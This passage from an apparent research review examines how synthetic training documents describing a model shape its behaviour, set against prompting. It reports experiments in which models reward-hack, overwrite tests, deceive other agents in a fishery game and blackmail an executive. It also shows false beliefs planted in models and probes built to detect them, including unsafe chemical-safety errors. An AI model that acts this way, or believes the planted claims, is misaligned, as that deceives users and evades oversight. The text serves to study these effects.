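Pangolin's score of zero also depends on the wording of the test. In a harder version, the prompt referred only to "Latent's AI assistant" and never named Pangolin. Some training documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin spoke German, but none stated both. The best model averaged only 9% on these two-step questions. Yet with one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered most of them in German. Nothing in that prompt hinted at German, so the models must have combined information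 from the two sets of documents. A model can therefore learn a description and still show no sign of it under a particular test prompt.

On the one-step questions, with paraphrases and demonstrations, scores rose with model size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 14%, 29% and 37% for the three larger ones. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions about as well as possible when asked about them in new ways, but they were much worse at acting on them. A test of whether a model knows its description will therefore overstate how much the description affects its behavior, especially in small models.

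In real training data, descriptions of a model also contradict each other. Berglund and colleagues imitated this with two invented news sources that disagreed about each chatbot, and added demonstrations that usually agreed with one of them. When the demonstrations matched that source 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated the source's descriptions of new chatbots in 92% of cases. The experiment tested only recall, and the group's early attempts to test behaviour in the same way were inconclusive.

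### Documents about Claude cheating

Cheating on a task is more serious than answering as Pangolin. In a January 2025 study at Anthropic that they called preliminary, Hu and colleagues wrote two corpora about reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. One corpus, of 149.9 million tokens, describes Claude as trying to maximise reward and always hacking when it can. The other, of 92.3 million tokens, describes Claude as trying to do what users intend and never hacking. Neither corpus contains demonstrations of hacking.

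The group trained several pretrained models on each corpus for three passes. They then gave the models requests that encouraged minor cheating, such as writing a highly persuasive technical review of a phone. A reply counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. Since the models had no post-training, the prompt included a few example transcripts, all honest.

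| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude always hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest of a series: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

One corpus raised the rate of reward hacking and the other lowered it, which is the best evidence that the content of the descriptions mattered. Both corpora use words about reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so mere exposure to the subject can't explain the opposite effects. The corpora differ in length, but most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens of training. The effect is small in absolute terms. In the XL model, the documents added about four hacks per hundred tasks, and some grading criteria were loose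 enough for a well-behaved model to break them occasionally.

Two models didn't follow the pattern. Documents about a hacking Claude did not increase hacking in the model labelled L, and the group doesn't know why. In the small model, S, documents about an honest Claude did not reduce hacking, perhaps because 10–15% of its replies were off-task anyway.

Reward-seeking reasoning, in which the model's working notes mention maximising reward, changed more consistently. The "always hacks" corpus increased it in every model, and by more in larger ones. The "never hacks" corpus also increased it somewhat, probably because some of its documents explain that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. A model can evidently pick up a topic from documents meant to steer it away from it. Similarly, in a forum research note on negated reward hacking, documents denying that a model used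 particular hacks made it mention those hacks more often, as did documents affirming that it used them.

The corpora describe Anthropic's training environments as well as Claude's aims. The "always hacks" documents describe the environments as easy to cheat and hacking as the most efficient way to earn reward, while the "never hacks" documents describe them as completely secure. A model could therefore cheat more because it learned that it is a cheat, or because it learned that cheating works. A researcher studying trained identity would want to vary these two kinds of claim separately.

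### What later training left behind

Hu and colleagues next trained the Haiku versions with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, to see the effects in models that could hold a conversation. Models trained on the "always hacks" documents then showed more of every bad behaviour the group measured. They deceived more often in the tempting tasks, and more often told users who had stated political views what those users would probably like to hear. The "never hacks" documents reduced this sycophancy but had no effect on deception.

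The most serious behaviour, overwriting the test, was rare. In a set of Python puzzles, the prompt included the grading code, with comments pointing out that a submission could overwrite the test. The "always hacks" model tried to do this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents and 0.01% for the "never hacks" model. Only the "always hacks" model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

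Most of these effects weakened after more realistic post-training, which was either supervised training on conversations or RL that rewarded helpful, harmless and honest replies.

| Behaviour | After formatting RL | After supervised training | After RL for helpful, harmless and honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Higher with "always hacks", lower with "never hacks" | Slightly higher with "always hacks", no effect of "never hacks" | Slightly higher with "always hacks", lower with "never hacks" |
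| Reward-seeking reasoning | Higher with both, especially "always hacks" | Higher with both, by less than 1% | Higher with both, by less than 1% if the scratchpad was hidden |
| Political sycophancy | Higher with "always hacks", lower with "never hacks" | No significant effect with the production data mix | A rise from one corpus or a fall from the other, with no clear pattern |
| Deception | Higher with "always hacks" | No increase left | No increase left, except from 0.1% to 1.5% in a version with an open scratchpad |
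| Overwriting tests | Rare, but higher with "always hacks" | Zero or within error of it | Zero or within error of it |

Some of the slight increases in reward hacking may be noise. The group suggests that supervised training removed more than RL because it uses replies from elsewhere, whereas RL trains the model on its own replies, which the documents have already influenced. The group tested the two separately and expects a production pipeline using both to remove even more.

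But descriptions can also affect what a model learns later, even if they have little visible effect at first. Berglund and colleagues showed this with Pangolin and a reward that had a loophole. They asked LLaMA-7B how Pangolin would review various films, and trained it with RL on

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y),

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and is_german is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. A cheerful English review earns at most 1 point, and any German review earns at least 10. RL can reinforce only the replies that a model actually produces, however, and a model answering an English question about a film almost never tries German. Models that had trained on the other chatbots' descriptions but not Pangolin's never found the loophole, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94. Models that had also trained on Pangolin's description answered in German 88% of the time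 after 500 training steps and earned 9.16. The description only had to make German slightly more likely, and the reward did the rest.

Hu and colleagues found a weaker version of this. They first gave their models supervised training for helpfulness, after which reward-seeking reasoning was rare in all of them. They then used RL in a setting that rewarded hacks as well as honest solutions. All the models learned to hack more, but those that had earlier trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. A developer who tested these models just before the RL stage would have missed most of this difference.

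### Documents about the people who use AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) described the users of AI assistants instead of the assistant. The study is therefore less direct evidence about identity, but it is much better controlled. They built four corpora from the same 1,625 scenarios of AI use and matched the documents by task, setting and genre. The corpora differed in the reasons they gave for people's use of AI. In one version of a policy brief, researchers have an assistant review the literature so that the public can benefit from the findings, while in another they leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders. In the other two versions, the researchers are pursuing legitimate ambitions or simply getting the task done.

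They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,400 documents from each corpus, with three training runs per corpus. They then had the models play a trust game, in which the model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player. The game triples that amount, and the other player chooses how much to return. Some prompts included a record of how the other player had treated ten earlier partners.

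| Who decides the return, and their record | Average sent after prosocial documents | Average sent after antisocial documents |
|---|---|---|
| A person who repaid generously | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| An AI-assistant user who repaid generously | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A person who exploited partners | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device with the generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A random device with the exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.20 |

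The model trained on antisocial documents seemed to distrust people rather than being stingy in general, since it sent plenty of money when a device decided the return. Among people with a generous record, it distrusted AI users more than people in general. Oddly, the prosocial models sent nothing after seeing three exploitative exchanges, as the antisocial models did, but sent some money after seeing ten. Both groups also sent more than the original Qwen model when they had no record to go on, so the dollar figures are better evidence of a difference between the corpora than of a fall in trust below its normal level.

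The antisocial models also attributed bad intent to 78% of benign requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. They helped slightly less than the original model with benign requests, scoring 0.79 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). But they helped more with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 against 0.03.

The largest effects came from a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so they can fish indefinitely. Groups of five original Qwen agents lasted the full twelve months in all five runs. When one of the five was an antisocial agent, none of the fifteen groups lasted the year, and the average was 3.7 months. The antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. After all five had fished,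 about 37 tons remained, which could grow back only to about 73. In every run, the antisocial agent's private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. With one prosocial agent in its place, fourteen of fifteen groups lasted the year.

Distrust would explain the overfishing, since it makes sense to fish quickly if everyone else is about to, but it doesn't explain the lying as easily. The models may have become both more suspicious and more like the people in their documents. On a personality questionnaire, the antisocial models scored highest for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. But steering the models along a combined direction for roles and traits changed the amounts they sent in the trust game by at most $0.09, which is evidence against a simple change of persona, at least in that game.

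Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations. They regenerated the antisocial corpus with instructions to leave out descriptions of how assistants behave, and a single agent trained on it still ruined all fifteen groups. An agent trained on documents about misaligned AI ruined ten of fifteen, but its notes rarely contained plans to deceive. Equally gloomy documents about misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't make a model suspicious of its users. Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. But in OLMo, the prosocial version sent more than the antisocial one even to the exploitative device.

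### How much text it takes, and what it damages

These results may not carry over to real models, which don't train on such concentrated text about one claim. Hu and colleagues call the volume of documents a key limitation, and they placed all the documents at the end of pretraining, which made the claims more prominent than they would normally be. For beliefs, later evidence suggests that even a small share of documents can have a large effect. When Kumar and colleagues made antisocial documents 1% of the training tokens (about 430,000 of 42.6 million), the model endorsed the antisocial account of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

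The models' behaviour tracked the share of antisocial documents less closely than their reports about users did. Models trained on the 1% mixture sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 on average, and those trained only on antisocial documents sent $3.51. A small share of text can evidently change what a model reports about its users, but it is less clear how large a share is needed to change how the model treats them.

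Training on documents can also damage a model in ways unrelated to what the documents say. Hu and colleagues found that their document-trained models wrote fewer correct Python functions and reached lower scores during RL. In Kumar and colleagues' study, scores fell on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and social bias, though scores on grade-school maths barely changed. One group of antisocial agents stopped discussing fish and began analysing the hidden motives behind a request to "summarize the key findings", although nobody had made that request. This happened even after extra training meant to repair such failures.

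The damage makes the fishery results harder to interpret. Groups made up entirely of prosocial agents lasted the year in only six of fifteen runs, worse than the original model, although their documents described people as kind. General damage may therefore explain some of the collapse in all-antisocial groups, which lasted about a month. The mixed groups are more convincing, because a single prosocial agent with the same kind of training almost never ruined a group. It also helps to test ability before and after training, as *Behavioral Couplings* does for each of its behavioural profiles with the MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 benchmarks.

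### What a prompted control would add

These experiments show that descriptions in training documents can change a model's behavior. The same description in a prompt might change it just as much, but the experiments don't settle this because the main comparisons in the reward-hacking and AI-user studies are between models trained on different documents or on none.

Berglund and colleagues also tested a prompted version of the chatbot tasks, and prompting consistently outperformed training. The gap was larger for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. However, their prompt instructed the model to answer in German, after examples of a model following other instructions, while the training documents only described a chatbot that answered in German. The comparison helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that fails to use what it has learned,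 but it is weaker evidence about whether describing a character works better in a prompt or in training.

A fairer test would keep the wording as similar as possible and allow for the damage that training does. Write B(θ, s) for the rate of a behaviour with weights θ and system prompt s, and ∅ for no system prompt. Let θ_D be a model trained on the description and θ_N one trained on matched neutral documents. Then

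effect of documents = B(θ_D, ∅) − B(θ_N, ∅)

effect of the prompt = B(θ_N, s) − B(θ_N, ∅).

Both effects start from the neutral document-trained model, so general damage from this kind of training should mostly cancel out. Researchers could make this comparison with the corpora Kumar and colleagues already have. They could put the antisocial account of users in the system prompt of the model trained on documents about people just getting tasks done, then have it play the trust game. If the model sent almost nothing to an exploitative person but about $7 to a device with the same record, the prompt would have reproduced the distrust of people in particular. If it sent little to either, the prompt would only have made it more cautious in general.

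A model may take a system prompt as an order, so the description would be worth testing both as a direct statement and as a quoted article. Measuring rare behaviours would also require many samples. At the rates Hu and colleagues measured, the "always hacks" model would try to overwrite the tests about nine times in 10,000 Python puzzles, and the model without documents about twice.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows that an idea that works in a prompt may not work in documents. Its training documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. Earlier researchers had put a similar framing in prompts to stop a model that learns to hack from becoming broadly misaligned. Training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 such documents, some 200 million tokens, did not protect it. Putting the same framing in that model's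 prompt would help show whether the documents failed to convey the idea or the idea doesn't protect this model at all.

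## The same factual claims taught by documents and stated in a prompt

Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false claim with documents, stated the same claim to the original model in a system prompt, and gave both the same tests. The reward-hacking and AI-user studies did not make this comparison. The claims were about the world rather than the model. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

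### Twenty-four false claims

The group used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They wrote 24 claims, sorted into four grades by how badly each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Two grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Grade | Claims | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Contradicts basic knowledge |
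| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts news in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |

The cake claim is in the egregious grade, where documents worked least well. In its full version, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla.

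To give prompting a good chance, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts for each claim, making each as convincing as possible. They kept the one that did best when the model had to choose between complete accounts of the true and false versions. They ranked two alternatives lower, one that added 20 sample exchanges to the context, eight of which asserted the claim, and one that pasted in the universe context unchanged.

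The researchers also tried AlphaEdit, a method that directly changes a single association in the weights, such as the temperature linked to baking a cake. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each model's answers fitted the true or false version of the claim, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

Claims about events after the cutoff are the least useful for comparing the methods, because the original model often found the false version plausible anyway. On open-ended questions about these events, it also declined to answer half the time, compared with 20% for the document-trained models.

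### Indirect questions

The group first tested whether a model would use a claim when nobody asked about it. For the cake claim, they gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about the claim's consequences, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

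Prompts and documents both did well on all three, although both did worse on the practical tasks when the claims were egregious. The two methods could produce very similar answers. For example, one subtle claim was that traders unconsciously choose prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models both recommended them and cited the same invented researcher. Both methods also worked about as well when the group asked open-ended questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

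In one published example, though, the documents seem to have had more effect on the final answer than the prompt did. The question was how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programs combining psychology and finance. The document-trained model built its estimate of $66 million around the Fibonacci claim. The prompted model mentioned the claim but estimated $23 million, about the same as the AlphaEdit model, which didn't use the claim. Each model gave only one answer, so the difference could be chance.

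AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests, much worse than a good prompt. It stores the claim in the weights, as training on documents does, but it often changed one consequence of a claim without changing the others. Making many more edits per claim didn't help. Putting information in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it widely.

The variety of the documents seems to explain the difference. The group kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Paraphrases may teach a model to say that bakers use 450°F, but articles about oven repairs and kitchen burns also teach it what would follow if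 they did.

### Under challenge

Prompts and documents gave very different results once someone challenged the claim. The group tried three kinds of challenge:

- An instruction said that recent fine-tuning had taught the model something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles.
- A user showed the model a passage asserting the claim and asked what was false in it.
- A second model argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

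Prompted models often dropped the claim under each of these. Document-trained models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims.

The Kansas vote, in which voters actually rejected the amendment, shows the difference. When the instruction warned of false training, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, while the document-trained model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debate, the document-trained model defended that result with details from its universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually apologized and called its own account "problematic", but never quite said that the amendment had failed.

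A system prompt leaves the model's memory of the real vote in place, so the model can return to it when a user objects. The warning to ignore what they had been "taught" was arguably a harder test for prompted models, because "taught" could easily include the system prompt. But prompted models also often abandoned the prompted claim in the debate, which contained no such instruction.

Training on documents produced less robust agreement with claims as implausible as the cake temperature. When the group showed trained models an answer based on an egregious claim and asked them to find its errors, agreement with the claim fell substantially. In some cases it fell further when the group attributed the answer to another model. Also stating an egregious claim in a trained model's system prompt reduced the model's agreement with it. The prompt may have drawn attention to a claim that the model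 would otherwise have used without examining it.

To test whether the document-trained models were only pretending to believe the claims, the group told the original model to pretend that each claim was true. It gave the false answers to ordinary questions, but did so much less often when told to scrutinize its reasoning. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, it also stuck to subtle and before-cutoff claims much less often than the document-trained models did. The document-trained models were therefore probably not just pretending, at least for claims of those two grades.

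Evidence weakened belief in the trained claims more than argument did. An assistant trained on the cake documents might, for example, search the web for a recipe and find pages recommending 350°F. In tests of this kind, a simulated search returned a full account of the truth, and belief fell substantially. Search results supporting the false version misled the original model about as easily, so the group attributes the fall to a general sensitivity to authoritative text in the context.

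The same account had the most effect when it came from a search tool and the least when it appeared in a system prompt, which is where the main experiment put the prompted claims. In a debate, a model might hold to a cake temperature it had just found online more firmly than to one in its system prompt. Testing this would help show how much of the documents' advantage comes from changing the weights and how much from the weak authority of system prompts.

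### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer might detect that a claim conflicts with other facts it has learned. The group taught six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and used four methods to vary how long it reasoned. They asked for up to 30 steps, asked for more rigorous analysis, told it to think for between five seconds and a working day, and forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In every case, they told it to consider possible contradictions with other facts.

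None of these consistently reduced the model's belief in the claims with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Beyond that, the model repeated itself. In one answer about cakes, it recalled that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched from false to true when the claim was egregious, and from true to false when the claim was more plausible.

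The group suggests that training for reasoning gives models little practice in questioning their own firm beliefs, so future models might do better. Size alone doesn't seem to help, since across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as much as smaller ones.

### What the probes found

The group's truth probe calculates

p(true) = σ(w · h + b),

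where h is the list of activations at the statement's last token in layer 35, σ is the logistic function, and training sets w and b. The 200 training statements sorted companies, artists, plants and so on into the right or wrong category. The group then gave the model multiple-choice questions about each claim with an answer filled in. For cakes, a success would mean that the probe scored 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

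Probes classified most of the claims as true whether they were taught by documents or stated in a prompt, though not the most egregious ones. By this measure, a prompt changes more than the model's choice of words. But the model still abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so it may not defend a claim in an argument even if a probe classified that claim as true beforehand. When the researchers added the warning about false training before measuring, the prompted claims weakened more than the trained ones.

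They also tried a harder test, which they called adversarial probing. They used synthetic documents to teach 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't trained it on. They then trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the last, repeating this for every topic. If any single direction in the activations separated true claims from planted falsehoods, this test should find it. Because the 20 true facts were also taught with synthetic documents, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting recent synthetic training.

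The probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed all of the document-taught claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Even a probe trained to detect such claims can therefore misclassify a plausible one taught by documents as ordinary knowledge, though it would probably still detect a claim as implausible as the cake temperature.

A claim can stand out without the model disbelieving it. The group broke an adversarial probe down into simpler features and found one for conspiracy theories and one for hypothetical scenarios, but also some for things being normal or conventional. Synthetic documents use words like "surprising" far more often than web text does, so the probe may have been detecting a quirk of how Claude writes about false facts.

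### Training a model to believe its prompt

A prompted claim may be weak because the model treats it as something it has been told. Sutradhar and Roger tried to change how models treat the prompt by training them with a marked slot in it for facts. They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on about half a million examples covering 1,025 facts. The examples included ordinary requests with the slot empty or holding an irrelevant fact, because models trained on the documents alone tended to accept false facts even when the slot was empty.

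Mentioning the prompt counted as a failure, even if the model did so only in its reasoning. The original model went along with some prompted facts but almost always gave the prompt as its source. After training on 100 facts, the model used new facts as its own knowledge on 65% of simple questions, and this rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training facts.

On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model came close to models that had each learned a single fact from documents about that fact. On practical tasks, it mentioned the prompt much more often than they did. It also fell short on questions about events after the cutoff, perhaps because it had no memory of them and so attributed the information to the prompt.

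The remaining weakness was again that the trained model often gave up the prompted fact when challenged. In one test, the user said that reliable sources contradicted the model, and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model kept the prompted fact through both objections in 0.6% of conversations. The trained model did so in 47%, which was still less often than models trained on documents about the single fact.

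The trained model abandoned about half of the false facts when a user objected, even though its activations showed almost no sign that it treated them as false. Among the ten most prominent words decoded from the original model's activations just after a false fact in the prompt, an average of 0.534 were words like "false", compared with 0.007 after a true fact. The trained model averaged 0.013 after false facts and 0.010 after true ones. These counts didn't predict which facts it would abandon.

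The original model's high count seems to conflict with the earlier probe results, where prompted claims looked true. But Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model and chose the best of 20 persuasive prompts, whereas these facts were bare sentences in a slot. A probe also classifies a statement as either true or false, while the word count can detect doubts that the model hasn't expressed.

A further round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning their source. This raised the share of facts it kept through both objections to 55%, but it also made the main measure of belief harder to trust, since the model might have learned only to avoid mentioning the prompt. Before this extra training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new facts but did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time, having mostly learned to follow whatever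 facts were placed in the prompt.

The method avoids some of the damage caused by training on documents about one false fact. On average, the original Qwen3-8B gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, a 0.8% chance of being real. Training on a single unrelated false fact raised that average to 34%, possibly because learning one false claim too confidently makes a model more likely to accept others. The average was 12% for the model trained to use the slot.

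### When information in the prompt generalizes better

A controlled study at Google DeepMind, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion about training and prompting. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash new information, either by fine-tuning it on a set of texts or by putting the same texts in its context, and then tested what it could infer. They used invented people and nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on knowledge from pretraining.

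The clearest result came from an existing dataset of fictional celebrities. Each training text named a person and then described her, for example as the director of a certain film. In the test, the model had to supply the name from the description. It was almost always right when the texts were in its context, but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, because it tended to answer with names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question.

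The differences were smaller in other tests. In one, a training text stated that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another, the model learned that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. In both, the model did better with the texts in context than when trained on them.

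The gap was also smaller when the facts belonged to a larger system. Lampinen and colleagues took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Fine-tuned models could reverse some of these facts, perhaps because related facts in other articles pointed to the same answer. Prompting was still better overall, though it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the articles.

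These results conflict with the belief-depth study less than they seem to. Slocum and colleagues found that documents and prompts both did well on indirect questions. Documents were better at keeping a false claim in place when someone challenged it, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't test that. Lampinen and colleagues also used invented facts, such as those about femp, which had no true version that anyone could remind Gemini of.

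The training texts also differed. The celebrity texts stated facts in only one direction, so the model had to infer the rest. In SDF, the language model that writes the documents makes many of those inferences and includes them in the text. Lampinen and colleagues added a similar step before fine-tuning. They had a model infer what it could from the training texts in its context, including reversed statements, and added the results to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set did about as well as prompting, and sometimes better.

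If every training text for the cake claim reads "Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F", a model might complete that sentence perfectly and still fail to answer "cakes" when a user asks what bakers cook at 450°F. The model has less to infer when some articles start from the temperature and others discuss burnt crusts or oven repairs. The poor results from paraphrases in the belief-depth study fit this explanation well.

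The studies also differed in how much text they used for each method. Lampinen and colleagues gave both versions of their model the same texts, except that for the largest sets they put only an eighth of the texts in the context. The belief-depth study compared one system prompt with 20 million tokens of documents. This fairly compares two practical methods, but it can't show that a sentence has more effect in the weights than in the context. The evidence suggests that the same sentence has more effect in the context, at least when the model has to draw inferences from new facts.

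### Which results should carry over to self-descriptions

Slocum and colleagues list their focus on isolated facts as a limitation, since many uses would require teaching values or connected sets of beliefs. Some of their results should still apply to a model's character. For example, varied documents should teach a preference for American cheese better than paraphrases would, because the model has to use the preference in situations that no single sentence covers.

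Plausibility should matter too. Before training, the group measured how much probability the original model gave to each false answer in a two-way choice. That probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests of what the documents had taught. The model's own ratings of plausibility predicted much less of it. Researchers could run the same check on self-descriptions by measuring how likely a model is to choose "I prefer American cheese" before they write any documents.

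The group also trained a model on conversations that each began with a system prompt telling it to pretend that a false account was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the account as true. By contrast, labeling each training document as false did little to stop the model from treating its claims as true, except when the claims were egregious. The group suggests that when a model is told to pretend, a separate, role-playing part of it absorbs the training. If so, training on conversations that begin with an instruction to play a cheese lover might teach a role without changing the assistant's ordinary preferences, while training on documents would avoid this problem.

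Resistance to challenge should be tested separately for self-descriptions, because they are harder to disprove than false facts. A user can prove an operator's prompt wrong if it says that cakes bake at 450°F. But a prompt saying that the assistant prefers American cheese may make that true, so the user has no outside evidence to cite and the model has less reason to back down. Models could therefore maintain prompted self-descriptions under challenge better than prompted false facts, which would narrow the advantage that documents had in the debates.

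Truth probes are also harder to interpret for self-descriptions. Training can make "I prefer American cheese" true of a model, so a probe that scores the statement as true might be right. The probe was trained on statements about companies and plants, so it may not work well on statements about preferences.

The cake claim also doesn't raise the amnesiac's problem of connecting a description to oneself, which experiments with Qwen3 test directly.

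Sutradhar and Roger make no claim about whether the model believes facts about its own situation, because a change in behaviour could just mean that it is going along with the prompt. They gave a Qwen3.6-27B model, trained to use the slot, the role of an email assistant called Alex that could blackmail an executive. With no stated goal, the model blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 runs. The number rose to 23 when the system prompt gave it the primary goal of putting practical results ahead of ethics. When the same goal appeared in the slot as a fact about Alex, the number was 14, too close to 11 to count as a clear effect. But the wording also differed, because the system prompt addressed the model as "you" and the slot described Alex in the third person. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model ignored the goal because it was in the slot or because it didn't take a fact about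 Alex as an instruction to itself.

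## Whether the model treats the described character as itself

To adopt a mistake that documents attribute to Qwen3, a model has to treat Qwen3 as itself as well as believe the documents. With a claim such as "bakers use 450°F", it only has to believe the claim. In 2026, researchers tested whether Qwen3-32B treats Qwen3 as itself, using documents that attributed a false belief to Qwen3 and also gave the correct answer. A model that treated these documents as ordinary news could report the error without making it.

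### Teaching Qwen3 about its own mistakes

One set of documents was about pyruvate dehydrogenase, an enzyme complex that needs a helper molecule called lipoic acid. The documents stated that Qwen3 wrongly believes the enzyme doesn't need lipoic acid. The researchers call the claim about Qwen3 the meta-belief and the false claim about the enzyme the direct belief.

They trained the model for one pass over about 20,000 documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, with the usual masked tag and two web pages for every document. None of the training examples showed Qwen3 making the error. They then asked the model eight questions about the meta-belief, such as which AI model gets this enzyme wrong, and eight about the enzyme itself. The model answered each question four times, and a second language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the belief on a scale from 1 to 10.

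The researchers repeated the questions under five conditions:

- A short system prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, made by Alibaba Cloud.
- A long one, similar to the prompts of commercial products, also named it as Qwen.
- A role-play prompt told it to imitate Qwen3 as well as it could.
- Another prompt told it that it was Claude, made by Anthropic.
- The last condition had no system prompt.

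The Claude prompt is the important control. If the documents had only confused the model about enzymes, the model should give the wrong answer whatever name the prompt gives it.

To compare training with prompting, the researchers gave the original model a random selection of the same documents, up to 30,000 tokens or roughly thirty documents. They put the documents in the user's first message, which ended by asking whether they were all in English, and asked the real question afterwards.

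### What changed when the prompt named Qwen3

The trained model reported Qwen3's error under all five conditions. It made the error itself most often when told to role-play Qwen3, less often when the prompt named it as Qwen3, and less often still when the prompt named it as Claude or there was no prompt. With the documents in context, the original model also reported Qwen3's error, but it didn't adopt the false belief under any system prompt.

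The two kinds of belief separate cleanly in the published answers, although the researchers picked those answers for their extreme scores. Under the name Qwen3, the trained model answered that the enzyme works without lipoic acid and made up recent research on how it does so. Under the name Claude, it answered that the enzyme needs lipoic acid, but it could still describe Qwen's supposed error in detail.

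The researchers tried other false beliefs too, with mixed results:

| Subject of Qwen3's supposed error | Could the error hurt a user? | Did the trained model make the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipoic acid | No | More often when named as Qwen3 |
| The metal in the enzyme carbonic anhydrase | No | More often when named as Qwen3 |
| Carnitine, a compound in the body | No | More often when named as Qwen3 |
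| Haemoglobin | No | Not much, even when named as Qwen3 |
| Whether the Great Wall is visible from space | No | As often when named as Claude |
| Nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound | Yes | Less than for lipoic acid |
| Diethyl ether | Yes | Little |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Yes | Little |
| Whether eating Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, is safe | Yes | Very little, except in role-play |

The Claude prompt worked just as well for the Great Wall claim, so that result isn't evidence that the model identified with Qwen3. Many people believe that the wall is visible from space, so the claim must have appeared in the model's pretraining data, and the documents may only have made it more prominent. The haemoglobin result is harder to explain. Of the apparently harmless errors the researchers report, it was the only one that the model largely failed to adopt under Qwen3's name.

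The prompts naming Qwen3 produced false answers by training step 500 when the model answered without reasoning, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score when it reasoned first. This is a little surprising if the model is working out what Qwen3 would say, since reasoning should help with that. The delay fits better with a quick association between the name and the false claim, which the model can correct if it recalls the truth while reasoning.

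The researchers had expected a much stronger effect and consider the experiment a negative result overall. They think the character reading mostly describes Qwen3-32B better than the predictor reading does, though there are some signs of prediction.

### Errors that could hurt someone

Nickel carbonyl forms at room temperature and is acutely toxic. After training on documents in which Qwen3 believes that the compound forms only above 200°C, the model sometimes repeated the error under Qwen3's name, and in one answer it added that an ordinary laboratory fume hood was adequate protection. It repeated the error less often than it did with lipoic acid, however. One explanation is that the model has values of its own and won't endanger a user just to match a description of itself.

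Alternatively, the harmful errors may be less plausible than the harmless ones. The researchers doubt this explanation, saying that plausibility hasn't usually mattered much in earlier work with synthetic documents and that their claims are much more believable than the egregious ones in the belief-depth study. But the harmful errors could still be less believable than the harmless ones. The model also probably knew about Tide Pods before the experiment, because eating them was a notorious craze in 2018.

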